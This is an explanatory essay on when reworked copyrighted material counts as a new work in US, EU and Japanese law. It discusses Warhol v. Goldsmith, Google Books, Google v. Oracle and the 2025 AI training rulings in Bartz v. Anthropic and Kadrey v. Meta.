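# Transformative Use and AI: When Reworked Copyrighted Material Counts as a New Work in the United States, the European Union and Japan

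## How copyright law asks whether a work is new

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, song, photograph or computer program, exclusive rights over it for a limited term, which in the United States is normally the author's life plus 70 years. During that term, others generally need permission to copy the work or make new versions of it, but the law limits these rights because nearly every writer, musician and painter builds on earlier work. *Transformative use* is the American name for one ground on which copying may be excused. A use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original, and a US court is more likely to excuse such a use. The European Union and Japan have no doctrine of that name, but their courts hear the same kinds of dispute over samples, parodies, collages and now generative AI, which is software that produces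 text, images or sound on request after its developers have trained it on a very large body of existing works. In the United States, nearly one hundred lawsuits against generative AI were active in the spring of 2026, according to the copyright attorney Barbara Bruni in *Training on Trial*.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves what is expressed free for everyone to use. Section 102 of the US Copyright Act, *Subject matter of copyright*, protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium, but excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation. Facts are also unprotected. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example. Its commentary adds, citing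 the Supreme Court, that a compilation of facts generally qualifies for copyright, although the facts in it do not. Article 2 of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty (1996) draws the same line between expression and ideas.

The line between idea and expression is hard to place in practice. Anyone may write a novel about an orphan at a school for wizards, but not reprint the chapters of an existing one. A writer who retells someone else's book scene by scene in fresh words probably infringes too, because a plot worked out in enough detail counts as expression. In a 1930 case about a play and a film in which a Jewish and an Irish family quarrel over their children's marriage, Judge Learned Hand thought that nobody would ever be able to fix the boundary. He found that the film had taken only the theme and some stock characters, so its makers won.

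Copyright protects expression but not style, so a painter cannot own a palette, nor a band a genre. This matters for AI because users often ask for work "in the style of" somebody. Bruni argues that such outputs strain the distinction, since software can produce imitations so quickly and cheaply that they may crowd out the originals without copying any one of them. The worry is reasonable, but the distinction does not depend on volume. If one imitation is lawful because it takes only style, ten thousand are lawful on the same ground, and an author who objects needs another argument. American judges disagree about whether copyright law provides one.

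A copyright owner's rights cover more than literal copying. The U.S. Code's *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, section 106 of the Copyright Act, lists reproduction and the preparation of "derivative works" as separate rights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States* defines a derivative work, or adaptation, as one based on an earlier work, such as a translation, musical arrangement, film version, abridgment or any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed or adapted. Congress's notes on the section, reprinted in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), explain that reproduction requires a fixed copy, whereas an improvised ballet can infringe the adaptation right even if nobody records it. According to the notes, the later work must also incorporate some portion of the earlier one, so the owner of a novel's copyright has no claim on a work by another writer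 whom the novel merely prompted to try the same subject.

Japan's Copyright Act likewise has one article for reproduction and another for adaptation. EU legislation harmonises the reproduction right and leaves adaptation largely to the member states.

Congress gave copyright owners control over works that *transform* the original, but American courts excuse some uses because they are *transformative*. A film of a novel changes nearly everything about it, from the medium to the dialogue, and the producer still needs a licence. The amount of change therefore cannot be the whole test, and in much of the American case law, courts try to work out what else matters.

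### Two meanings of "new work"

People who ask whether something is a new work may want to know whether it infringes an earlier copyright, or whether it can have a copyright of its own. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Someone who translates a living novelist's book without permission infringes the novelist's copyright, even though the translation involves thousands of creative choices. A picture that a program generates from a one-line prompt may infringe nothing, because it resembles no earlier work, and still have no copyright of its own.

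Copyright in the United States requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named his "Creativity Machine" as sole author, but added that people who use AI as a tool can still be authors. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). How much a human must contribute is less settled. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as an author. The artist Jason Allen, who wrote more than 600 prompts for one image, is challenging the Office's refusal to register it, and his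 request for judgment was before a federal court in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

To prove infringement, a claimant must first show that the later maker drew on the earlier work, since two people who independently write the same melody do not infringe each other's copyright. Japanese lawyers call this requirement reliance. The claimant must then show that the later maker took protected expression. If the later maker took only an idea, a fact or a style, the claim fails. A defendant who did take protected expression needs a permission in the law, such as fair use or a statutory exception. A result can therefore be "new enough" either because it contains none of the original's protected expression or because fair use or an exception permits what it does contain.

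### Where AI touches a work

With an AI system, there is usually more than one act to examine. Suppose a company wants to use a novel. Its staff first get a copy, which they may buy and scan, scrape from a website or download from a pirate library, and they store it in a dataset with millions of others. They then use it to train a model, which is a very large set of numbers. The training software copies the text into memory, has the model predict it piece by piece, and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The company can run the resulting file of numbers on its own servers or publish it for download. Usually nobody can get the novel back out of that file, but sometimes a prompt makes the model reproduce long passages, which lawyers and engineers call memorisation.

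Two more acts happen once the model is in use. The first is retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a reader asks about the novel, the system may search the web, fetch a review or an extract, and give it to the model to use in its answer. Retrieval can involve works that were never in the training data. The second act is producing the output, which might be a quotation, a summary, a sequel, or a story that takes nothing from the novel.

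Courts have ruled on different steps in this chain, and headlines tend to reduce the rulings to "AI training is legal" or "AI training is illegal". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) maps several of these rulings as of February 5, 2026. In Hamburg, an appeal court found that a dataset compiled by the nonprofit LAION fell within the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. A further appeal was pending. The ruling concerns the people who gathered the material, and a commercial developer who trains a model on it would have to justify its own copying.

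The Hangzhou Internet Court in China allowed AI training on copyrighted works on condition that the model does not produce infringing outputs. It reasoned that training is not meant to reproduce the works' original expression.

Courts in London and Munich reached what look like opposite answers on whether a finished AI model contains copies of protected works. The High Court in London rejected the photo agency Getty Images' argument that Stability AI's image model was itself an infringing copy, because nobody had proved that the model stored any of the photographs. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics belonging to members of GEMA, the German music rights society, because prompts could make the models reproduce them. Much of the difference lies in the evidence, since the Munich judges had the reproduced lyrics in front of them and the London court had no evidence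 of a memorised photograph. The Getty ruling also did not settle anything about training, because each country's copyright law governs only acts within its borders and the judge had no claim before her about training outside the United Kingdom.

A single defendant can also win at one stage and lose ground at another. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its model Claude was fair use. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) reports that in the same ruling he refused to grant Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without trial, on the pirated copies it had allegedly kept as a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim. The ruling on training concerned a model whose outputs did not substantially reproduce the books, so it would be a poor guide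 to a chatbot that recites lyrics, and a worse one to a system that fetches the day's newspaper and summarises it for someone who would otherwise have bought a copy.

The act, the evidence for it, and the harm it can do to the owner change from stage to stage, and often the defendant does too. Bruni observes that generative models can produce anything from near-identical reproductions to entirely novel creations, and that this makes it hard for courts to judge the technology as a whole. Perhaps they should not try, since photocopiers have no general legal status either.

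### Three ways to write the permissions

The US Congress left most questions of fair use to judges. Section 107 of the Copyright Act, the fair use provision, directs them to weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, and any kind of use may in principle qualify. Judges could therefore apply the 1976 statute to large language models without new legislation, but a developer learns whether its conduct was lawful only after someone sues. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court ruled within days of each other that training on books was transformative, but they disagreed about how much pirated sources mattered and whether large numbers of competing AI works could count as market harm.

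The EU has a closed list of copyright exceptions, each permitting a particular kind of use. Article 5 of its 2001 copyright directive contains one compulsory exception, for certain temporary copies, and twenty that member states may choose to adopt. Later legislation added others, including the one for text and data mining that the Hamburg court applied. A judge cannot excuse a use that fits no exception, even if it is valuable, harmless and highly original. European disputes therefore depend on the meaning of words such as "quotation", "parody" or "pastiche", and only the legislature can add an exception for a technology that fits none. The advantage of a closed list is that people whose use is plainly covered know in advance that it is allowed.

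Japan also lists specific exceptions, and its courts have no general fair use power. But in 2018 the Japanese parliament rewrote some of these exceptions in broad terms. The best known, Article 30-4, permits uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments a work expresses. A defendant still needs an article that covers the use, but the article need not name the technology.

The design of a copyright system affects when in a case a court considers whether a work is new. In the United States, much of the argument takes place within the fair use defence. A European court may consider the question when deciding whether a song or image qualifies as pastiche. Japanese courts tend to consider it earlier, when deciding whether the later work is an adaptation at all, because no Japanese exception permits a work simply for being transformative.

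### The three-step test

Treaties limit the exceptions to copyright that any of these systems may allow. The main treaty, WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1979), dates from 1886, and its members have revised it several times. According to a study for WIPO, the Swiss delegate Numa Droz told the negotiators in 1884 that the public interest rightly sets limits to absolute protection. The convention has specific provisions on some permitted uses, including quotation and teaching, which KEI's *The Berne Convention revisions for limitations and exceptions to copyright* lists. Lawyers call the general rule for copying, in Article 9(2), the three-step test. It became part of the convention in 1967.

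Under that article, a country may permit reproduction without the author's consent if three conditions hold. The permission must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work (the ordinary ways owners earn money from it), and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. A narrow exception that destroys the ordinary market therefore fails, as does a harmless one with no clear boundaries. Berne's version covers only reproduction. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, extended the test to the other exclusive rights in copyright, and Article 10 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty applies it to the rights under that treaty.

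The test binds states, so a private person does not breach it by copying, and an American author cannot use it to sue an AI company. In a dispute that ended in 2000, the EU complained to the World Trade Organization about a US exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel found that the exemption covered most American eating and drinking places and close to half of all shops, which was too many for a "special case". The United States had therefore breached its obligations, but the bars had done nothing unlawful, and Congress left the exemption in place.

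Domestic law can apply all or part of the test to individual users. The EU's 2001 directive repeats the three conditions in Article 5(5), so a European court may require a use to satisfy them as well as fit an exception. Japan's Article 30-4 withdraws its permission where a use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, which is close to the last of the three conditions. Section 107 of the American statute contains no such clause. Scholars have long argued over whether a defence as open as fair use can meet the condition of "certain special cases", and no World Trade Organization panel has ruled on the point.

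## Warhol v. Goldsmith and the meaning of "transformative" in American law

The four factors of section 107 come with no instructions for weighing them. The section opens with examples of purposes that can make copying fair, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then directs judges to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education
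2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is to the whole
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

Judges consider all four factors, and the copier has to prove that the use was fair, since fair use is a defence. Most of the list comes from Justice Joseph Story, who set out similar considerations in an 1841 dispute over a biography of George Washington. When Congress wrote the factors into the statute in 1976, its committees said they meant to restate what judges were already doing.

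The second factor seldom settles a case, though copying a song is harder to excuse than copying a news broadcast. Under the third, even a short extract can be too much. The Nation magazine lost in the Supreme Court in 1985 after printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoirs, which the justices regarded as the heart of the book. Under the fourth, judges ask what would happen to the market if many people copied as the defendant did, counting lost income from adaptations as well as lost sales of the original. The justices in the Ford case called this the most important factor.

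The word "transformative" does not appear in section 107. Judges took it from a law review article and read it into the first factor.

### A judge's proposal and a rap parody

Leval, a trial judge in New York, wrote *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990) after an appeals court had disagreed with two of his fair use rulings. He admitted that his own decisions had followed no consistent theory, and he found none in other judges' decisions either. Judges were reacting to the facts of each case, so writers and publishers could only guess what a court would let them quote.

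He proposed that judges use the first factor to decide whether the copying is justified. Copyright exists to encourage work that benefits the public, so a judge should ask whether the copying serves that purpose, and the answer depends mainly on whether the use is transformative. In his sense, a use is transformative if it employs the material in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original. Merely repackaging the original does not qualify, but fair use is meant to protect someone who uses it as raw material for "new information, new aesthetics, new insights and understandings."

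One ruling that had troubled him concerned a biography of J.D. Salinger that quoted the novelist's unpublished letters. Leval had found fair use because the book as a whole was instructive. He now thought he should have judged each quotation separately, since the biographer had included some only because they made good reading. Others gave readers evidence for the biographer's claims. After losing on appeal, the biographer rewrote the book without the quotations and called some of the young Salinger's letters boastful. A reviewer who had seen the letters thought them self-deprecating, and readers could not tell who was right.

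Leval also saw a problem with the word "transformative". Someone who adapts a work could claim a right to copy it because an adaptation transforms the original. He answered that a transformative purpose does not guarantee that a fair use claim will succeed, and that extensive copying may weaken authors' incentives to write. His answer gave judges a reason to be careful, but no way to separate a transformative use from an ordinary adaptation.

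The U.S. Supreme Court adopted his term four years later in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote a version of Roy Orbison's ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group's manager offered the publisher full credit and a fee, the publisher refused, and the group released the song anyway. Nearly a quarter of a million copies had sold by the time the publisher sued. A federal appeals court ruled against the group, mainly because it presumed commercial copying to be unfair.

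Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, rejected the presumption that commercial use is unfair. Critics, reporters and scholars mostly work for money, so the presumption would have counted against nearly every purpose that section 107 gives as an example. He asked instead whether the new work merely replaces the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character", altering the original with new expression, meaning or message. The more transformative the new work, the less its commercial nature counts. Lawyers later disagreed over whether the test was a new purpose or a new meaning.

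Besides novelty, Souter considered whether a listener could reasonably take the rap as a comment on Orbison's song. He decided that one could, because its crude lyrics mocked the innocence of the original. He then distinguished parody from satire. A parodist has to copy the target for the audience to get the joke, but a satirist who uses a famous song to mock society at large could make the same point without it, and so needs a separate reason to borrow it.

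In *Campbell*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted only market substitution as harm under the fourth fair use factor. If a parody is so harsh that it destroys demand for the original, copyright law gives the owner no remedy, just as it gives a playwright none for a hostile review. Lost licensing fees for parodies do not count either, because few authors would license one. A publisher might license a straightforward rap cover, however, and neither side had offered evidence on whether 2 Live Crew had harmed the market for one. The Court therefore sent the case back without holding that the parody was fair use, and it also left open whether the group had repeated Orbison's bass riff too often.

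The decision nevertheless changed what lawyers argued about. *Making Sense of Fair Use* (Netanel, 2011) described fair use as a fundamentally different doctrine from that of ten or twenty years before, one in which transformative use had gained prominence over the market-centred approach of the Ford case.

It also made Leval's difficulty urgent, because the owner's right over derivative works already covers any form in which a work may be "transformed". The law professors Balganesh and Menell point out that the Court in *Campbell* avoided saying how its new test fitted with that right. If new expression, meaning or message were enough to make a use transformative, an adapter's fair use claim would grow stronger with every change. A studio that turned a novel into a film would have a better argument under the first factor than a student who photocopied a chapter.

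### The photograph and the sixteen portraits

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the meaning of "transformative" in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), a case that began with a photograph of the musician Prince. Lynn Goldsmith, a well-known rock photographer, took it in her New York studio in 1981 on assignment for Newsweek, which ran a different picture. She kept the copyright.

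In 1984 Vanity Fair wanted an illustration for an article about Prince, and Goldsmith's agency licensed her photograph of him as an "artist reference" for $400 and a credit. The licence allowed the magazine to print the illustration twice in its November issue, once on a full page and once at a smaller size, and granted no other rights. Andy Warhol made the illustration by cropping the photograph to the head, flattening it into high contrast, and tracing, painting and printing over it. The magazine published the resulting purple portrait with the credit.

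Warhol then made fifteen more works from the photograph, thirteen prints and two drawings, without Goldsmith's knowledge. After his death they passed to the Andy Warhol Foundation, which later parted with the originals but continued to license images of them.

After Prince died in 2016, Vanity Fair's parent company, Condé Nast, asked the Foundation about reusing the purple portrait in a commemorative magazine. It learned that there were other portraits and paid the Foundation $10,000 to use an orange one on the cover. Goldsmith received neither money nor a credit. She was selling to the same market; People magazine paid her $1,000 to use one of her Prince photographs in its own tribute issue. When she saw the orange cover, she recognised her photograph and told the Foundation that it had infringed her copyright. The Foundation sued first, asking a court to declare that it had not.

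The trial judge ruled for the Foundation. In his view, Warhol had turned Prince from a vulnerable, uncomfortable young man into an icon, and each portrait was immediately recognisable as a Warhol. In 2021 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed and decided all four fair use factors for Goldsmith. Its judges thought that a transformative use needs more than one artist's style laid over another's work. They also rejected the argument that the portraits were transformative because they were recognisable as Warhols, since that would give famous artists a privilege to plagiarise. They noted that Martin Scorsese's *The Irishman* is recognisably a Scorsese film, but he still had to license the book it was based on.

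When the Foundation appealed to the Supreme Court, it challenged only the ruling on the first fair use factor and did not contest the finding that the portraits were substantially similar to the photograph. The justices therefore ruled on only one of the four factors, which matters in judging how much they changed the law.

### Why the licence mattered more than the painting

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith on May 18, 2023. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion starts from the word "use" in section 107. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a judge must identify the particular use the owner objects to. By then, Goldsmith had dropped all her claims except those about the 2016 licence and similar future licences. The majority therefore gave no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the portraits, or whether anyone could display or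 sell them.

Leval, writing about the Salinger letters, had told judges not to let the merits of a whole biography excuse each quotation in it. Sotomayor applied the same reasoning on a larger scale when she refused to let the merits of a painting excuse each use its owner made of it.

The Foundation had supplied a magazine with a portrait of Prince to accompany stories about Prince, and Goldsmith licensed her photographs for that same use. The two uses therefore had substantially the same purpose, and the Foundation's was commercial. Under Sotomayor's rule, when both are true, the first factor is likely to weigh against the copier unless there is some other justification for copying.

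She used "justification" in two senses. In the broad sense, a use with a distinct purpose is justified because it adds to knowledge or art without taking the original's place. In the narrow sense, a use may be justified because the copier needs that particular work to achieve the new purpose, as a parodist does. Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans were justified in both senses. The company uses its label to sell soup, while the paintings comment on consumer culture, which they could hardly do without a label that everybody knows. But if the Foundation licensed one of those paintings to a soup company as its logo, that use might not be justified, because the painting would then serve the same purpose as the label.

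The portraits of Prince had no such link to Goldsmith's photograph. The Foundation argued that they exposed the dehumanising nature of celebrity. Even if a reader could find that message on the cover of a memorial issue, it did not comment on the photograph, which Goldsmith's agency had chosen and nobody had published when Warhol received it. The Foundation had found the photograph helpful for conveying a message. Sotomayor thought the same was true of nearly everyone who would like to borrow without paying, including musicians who want a sample and film-makers who want to shoot a sequel.

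The larger argument was about meaning, and the Foundation relied on the phrase in *Campbell* about new expression, meaning or message. Sotomayor replied that this could not be the whole test, because most adaptations would pass it. A remix of Prince's "Purple Rain" has a new sound, and the film of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* added performances, images and music, but their makers still need licences. In *Campbell*, 2 Live Crew had turned a rock ballad into rap with new words and a new attitude, but Souter still asked whether the result was parody, which would have been unnecessary if novelty were enough.

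Justice Sotomayor held that, to preserve the copyright owner's right over adaptations, the transformation that supports fair use must go beyond what makes something a derivative work. A judge may still have to work out what a new work conveys, as a reasonable person would perceive it, to decide whether the copier has a different purpose. Neither the artist's private intention nor a critic's interpretation decides the question. She also treated the difference in purpose as a matter of degree, to be weighed against commercial motive, which leaves later judges a good deal of discretion.

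### The dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought that the majority had focused on the commercial licensing of Warhol's portrait and overlooked how he had transformed the photograph. She asked the reader to imagine a magazine editor choosing between the two pictures. She argued that the editor would care which one to use because they look different and convey different things about Prince, and that Condé Nast had wanted the Warhol.

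In her dissent, Justice Kagan argued that the first fair use factor lets the copier show what the copying achieved, while the fourth protects the owner's income. She said the majority had counted the owner's side twice by asking under the first factor whether the Foundation was selling to Goldsmith's customers. She also thought the majority had misread the precedents, since 2 Live Crew and Google, in a 2021 software case, had both copied for profit and still won on the first factor because they had made something new. Licences did not solve the problem, she added, because owners sometimes refuse them, as Orbison's publisher had. She also cited Shakespeare, who took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* and some of its lines from an earlier poem, and Nabokov, whose *Lolita* shares its title and outline with an older story.

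Kagan's literary examples damage the majority's argument less than they seem to. Sotomayor answered that other limits on copyright, such as its expiry and the freedom to use ideas, cover most of them, and much of what Kagan described is borrowing of plots and forms, which may count as unprotected ideas. The exchange about film adaptations is harder to settle. Kagan would rely on the fourth factor to stop a film-maker who does not pay, and she could cite the 2021 opinion, which mentioned that example. Sotomayor objected that the first factor would then favour almost every adapter, and judges would have to overcome it each time to give owners a right that Congress had granted outright. Sotomayor has the stronger argument on the text of the statute.

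Kagan's stronger point is that whether two uses share a purpose depends on how broadly a judge describes them, so the choice of description can largely decide the argument. Both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince, but one could also say that Goldsmith's showed a human being and Warhol's a manufactured star. Sotomayor considered the narrower description and found the difference too small, given the commercial setting and the absence of any comment on the photograph. She gave no general rule for choosing between descriptions, and there may not be one.

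### Copying everything to do something else

Two rulings in the copier's favor show that a use can win under the first factor without changing a word of the original. Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the first, the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books from major research libraries without asking the copyright owners. The public could search the full text for free, learn which books contained a word and how often, and see up to three "snippets" of about an eighth of a page each. Researchers could also chart how the use of a phrase changed over centuries.

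Three authors argued that copying whole books could not be transformative. Leval readily found the search function transformative, since a list of the books that contain a word gives people information about those books that they could not otherwise find in lifetimes of reading. Google had to copy the whole text because users cannot search pages missing from the index. The snippets went further by showing the author's own sentences. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) notes that the judges thought the snippets added important value to a search that would otherwise show only whether and how often a term occurs.

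The limits Google had built in also mattered. Repeating a search brought up the same three snippets. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and it showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted. The Second Circuit found that, with these limits, the service did not give the public a substantial substitute for the books, "at least under present conditions".

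Leval returned in the opinion to the problem he had left open in 1990. He wrote that derivative works generally involve changes of form, such as recording a novel as an audiobook, while the copying that most clearly counts as "transformative" criticises the original or supplies information about it. An author's rights over adaptations therefore don't include a monopoly on information about her book. He also rejected the test preferred by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, which asked whether the new work complements the old one, as a nail does a hammer. Leval replied that a film often complements the novel it comes from, yet the studio still needs permission.

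The second ruling, *Google v. Oracle* (2021), is the software case Kagan referred to. To build its Android smartphone system, Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java platform, which belonged to Sun Microsystems and later to Oracle. The copied lines formed an interface, which named and organised ready-made tasks for programmers to call on. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks, but kept the interface so that people who knew Java could write for Android without learning new commands.

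The Supreme Court found Google's use of Sun's code to be fair. As the Court summarised its reasoning two years later, Google had put the code to work in a "distinct and different computing environment" and had taken only what it needed to include tasks useful on a phone. Shared interfaces let programs communicate and let programmers apply skills they already have. The functional nature of computer code also supported fair use, since copyright protects code less strongly than art.

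Google won both its case over scanned books and its case over lines of Java code without altering what it copied, while the Warhol Foundation lost with a picture that art historians could discuss at length. Sotomayor mentioned an older case in which a newspaper printed an unaltered photograph of a beauty queen to explain a dispute over her title, a use that was transformative because the photograph was itself the news.

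### How much the ruling narrowed fair use

One view is that the decision narrowed fair use very little. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed it for affirming important fair use precedents, and EFF lawyer Cara Gagliano told Spin that the opinion is limited by the facts of the case and largely repeats earlier formulations. EFF had filed a brief supporting the Warhol Foundation, so it had reason to read the defeat narrowly, but there is good evidence for its reading. Sotomayor quoted Leval's Google Books opinion with approval, and she gave a use that provides otherwise unavailable information about a work as an example of a distinct purpose. She also presented *Google v. Oracle* as an application of the same ideas.

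The title of Ochoa (2023), *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*, expresses the opposite view. Kagan put it more bluntly in her dissent, writing that the first-factor inquiry now lies "in shambles". Dissenters tend to describe the majority's rule at its worst, but the ruling did weaken defendants' position. For years a defendant could argue that new meaning made a use transformative, and the trial judge in this case had agreed. After 2023 a defendant who copies for a similar commercial purpose needs a reason for having taken that particular work.

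Sotomayor's reasoning supports the Google Books decision, which depended on a difference in purpose and on the lack of a substitute, but it makes *Google v. Oracle* look narrower. In 2021 the Court had praised Android as a highly creative and innovative tool, and Kagan thought that creativity was why Google won. She noted that Google and Sun had both wanted to market platforms for much the same tasks, so their purposes matched on a broad description, and that Google had not been commenting on Java at all. Sotomayor replied that the case had never made every innovative use transformative, and she emphasized the new setting and the fact that Google copied only what it needed. That is a fair reading of the 2021 opinion, but not the only one. It gives less help to a defendant whose best argument is that its product is new and impressive, an argument AI developers would soon make in the training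 cases.

Artists who work from other people's pictures have lost the most certainty, because they can no longer settle the question of fair use when they make a work. Each new licence raises it again. According to Wolters Kluwer's *How to Distinguish Transformative Fair Uses From Infringing Derivative Works?*, Warhol may have made the portraits lawfully, but Goldsmith's copyright could still restrict what their owners do with them later, though perhaps only in a narrow range of uses. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurring opinion that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, thought showing a portrait in a nonprofit museum, or printing it in a commercial book about twentieth-century art, might well be fair. Sotomayor said her analysis might differ for an art magazine running the portrait beside an article about Warhol.

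Kagan noticed that Gorsuch would leave artistic meaning out of the first factor, while Sotomayor still gives it some weight. Lower courts might use that difference to keep giving credit for what an artist adds. If they did, Kagan wrote, she would be happy to find that her warnings were wrong.

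## Books used to train Claude and Llama: Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on whether an AI company may copy books without permission to train a chatbot. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on June 23 (*Order on Fair Use*, 2025), and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on June 25 (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). Both found the training transformative and ruled for the company on that issue, but they disagreed about pirated copies and competition from AI-written books.

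Both rulings came at summary judgment, so a company could win only on undisputed facts. Where the evidence conflicted, Alsup assumed that the authors were right. He assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised their books and that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, and he still found the training fair. His disagreement with Chhabria about competition is therefore about the law rather than the facts.

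Alsup judged three groups of copies separately: those Anthropic made for training, its scans of books it had bought, and the pirated copies it kept in a library. The two judges decided the four fair use factors as follows.

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanned purchases | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: downloading and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against | For fair use |
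| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against | Against, with little weight |
| Amount taken | For fair use | For fair use | Against | For fair use |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against | For fair use, on this evidence |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Trial | Fair use, for these thirteen authors |

### How Anthropic got its books

The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic were the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. Early in 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding, its cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site. Anthropic could have bought books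 in many places, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog."

Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, "for legal reasons", but kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world." He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

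Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files into a central library that it planned to keep forever. Engineers picked sets of books from the library for each model. They made a working copy of each book, removed headers and page numbers, converted the text into numbers that stand for fragments of words, and copied the result repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made in this process.

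Software between Claude's users and the underlying model screened both prompts and responses, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their work. Alsup noted the absence of this allegation several times. He wrote that the case would be different if infringing outputs had reached users, and that the authors remained free to bring such a case.

### Why the training was fair and the library was not

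Anthropic argued that its single purpose, training, excused every copy it made along the way. Alsup read *Warhol* as requiring judges to examine each use separately.

Anthropic had used the books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text so that a model could write new text in reply to a user. Alsup called this transformative, "spectacularly so." The authors compared it to teaching a person to read and write with their books, which they said they should be able to refuse. Alsup accepted the comparison but rejected their conclusion, because readers may have to pay to get a book but don't pay again each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also objected that Anthropic wanted the creative parts of their work. He answered that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their best styles would break no law.

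Alsup's comparison of AI training to human reading explains why authors do not own what others learn from their books, but it does less to justify copying. A person who reads a novel makes no copy and needs no fair use defence, whereas Anthropic made many copies. Alsup's parallel with *Google Books* is stronger. In both cases, the copies served a purpose far removed from reading, and limits built into the service kept the books' text from the public.

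Alsup thought the authors had a better argument under the third factor. Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on no books at all if it had paid staff writers to produce examples, and under *Warhol* a copier who could have done without the borrowed work needs a strong reason for using it. But he reasoned that a model needs billions of words, and because Anthropic reasonably needed a great many books, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other. By that reasoning, no individual author can object, however good her book is. This fits *Warhol* only if training has a distinct purpose, because Sotomayor's demand for a reason to take a particular work matters most when the original and the copy serve similar purposes.

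Alsup briefly addressed the authors' complaint that training would lead to many competing works, writing that it was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works." In his view, copyright exists to promote original writing, not to protect authors against competition. He also held that the authors had no right to fees from any market in training licences.

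The bought books raised a narrower question, since the authors objected only to the change from paper to digital. Anthropic had paid for each book, destroyed it and replaced it with one file that it did not share outside the company. Alsup held that converting the books to save space and make the text searchable was transformative in itself. He compared it to a company copying journals it has bought onto microfilm. "Transformative" is an odd word for this, because the scan contains the same text as the book, and Leval had written in 1990 that repackaging was not enough. Alsup's better reason is that the number of copies never went up. Copyright gives the authors no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book, even if they might have wanted to charge more for a digital edition.

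Neither reason justified the seven million pirated copies. Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that nobody can claim a research purpose and then take any textbook she wants, because that would destroy academic publishing. Anthropic also kept every pirated book, including those it had decided never to train on again, and hundreds of engineers could copy from the collection. Alsup concluded that the library was a separate use from training. It was a free substitute for a library the company could have paid for, and later did pay for, and each pirated copy had displaced demand for a paid one.

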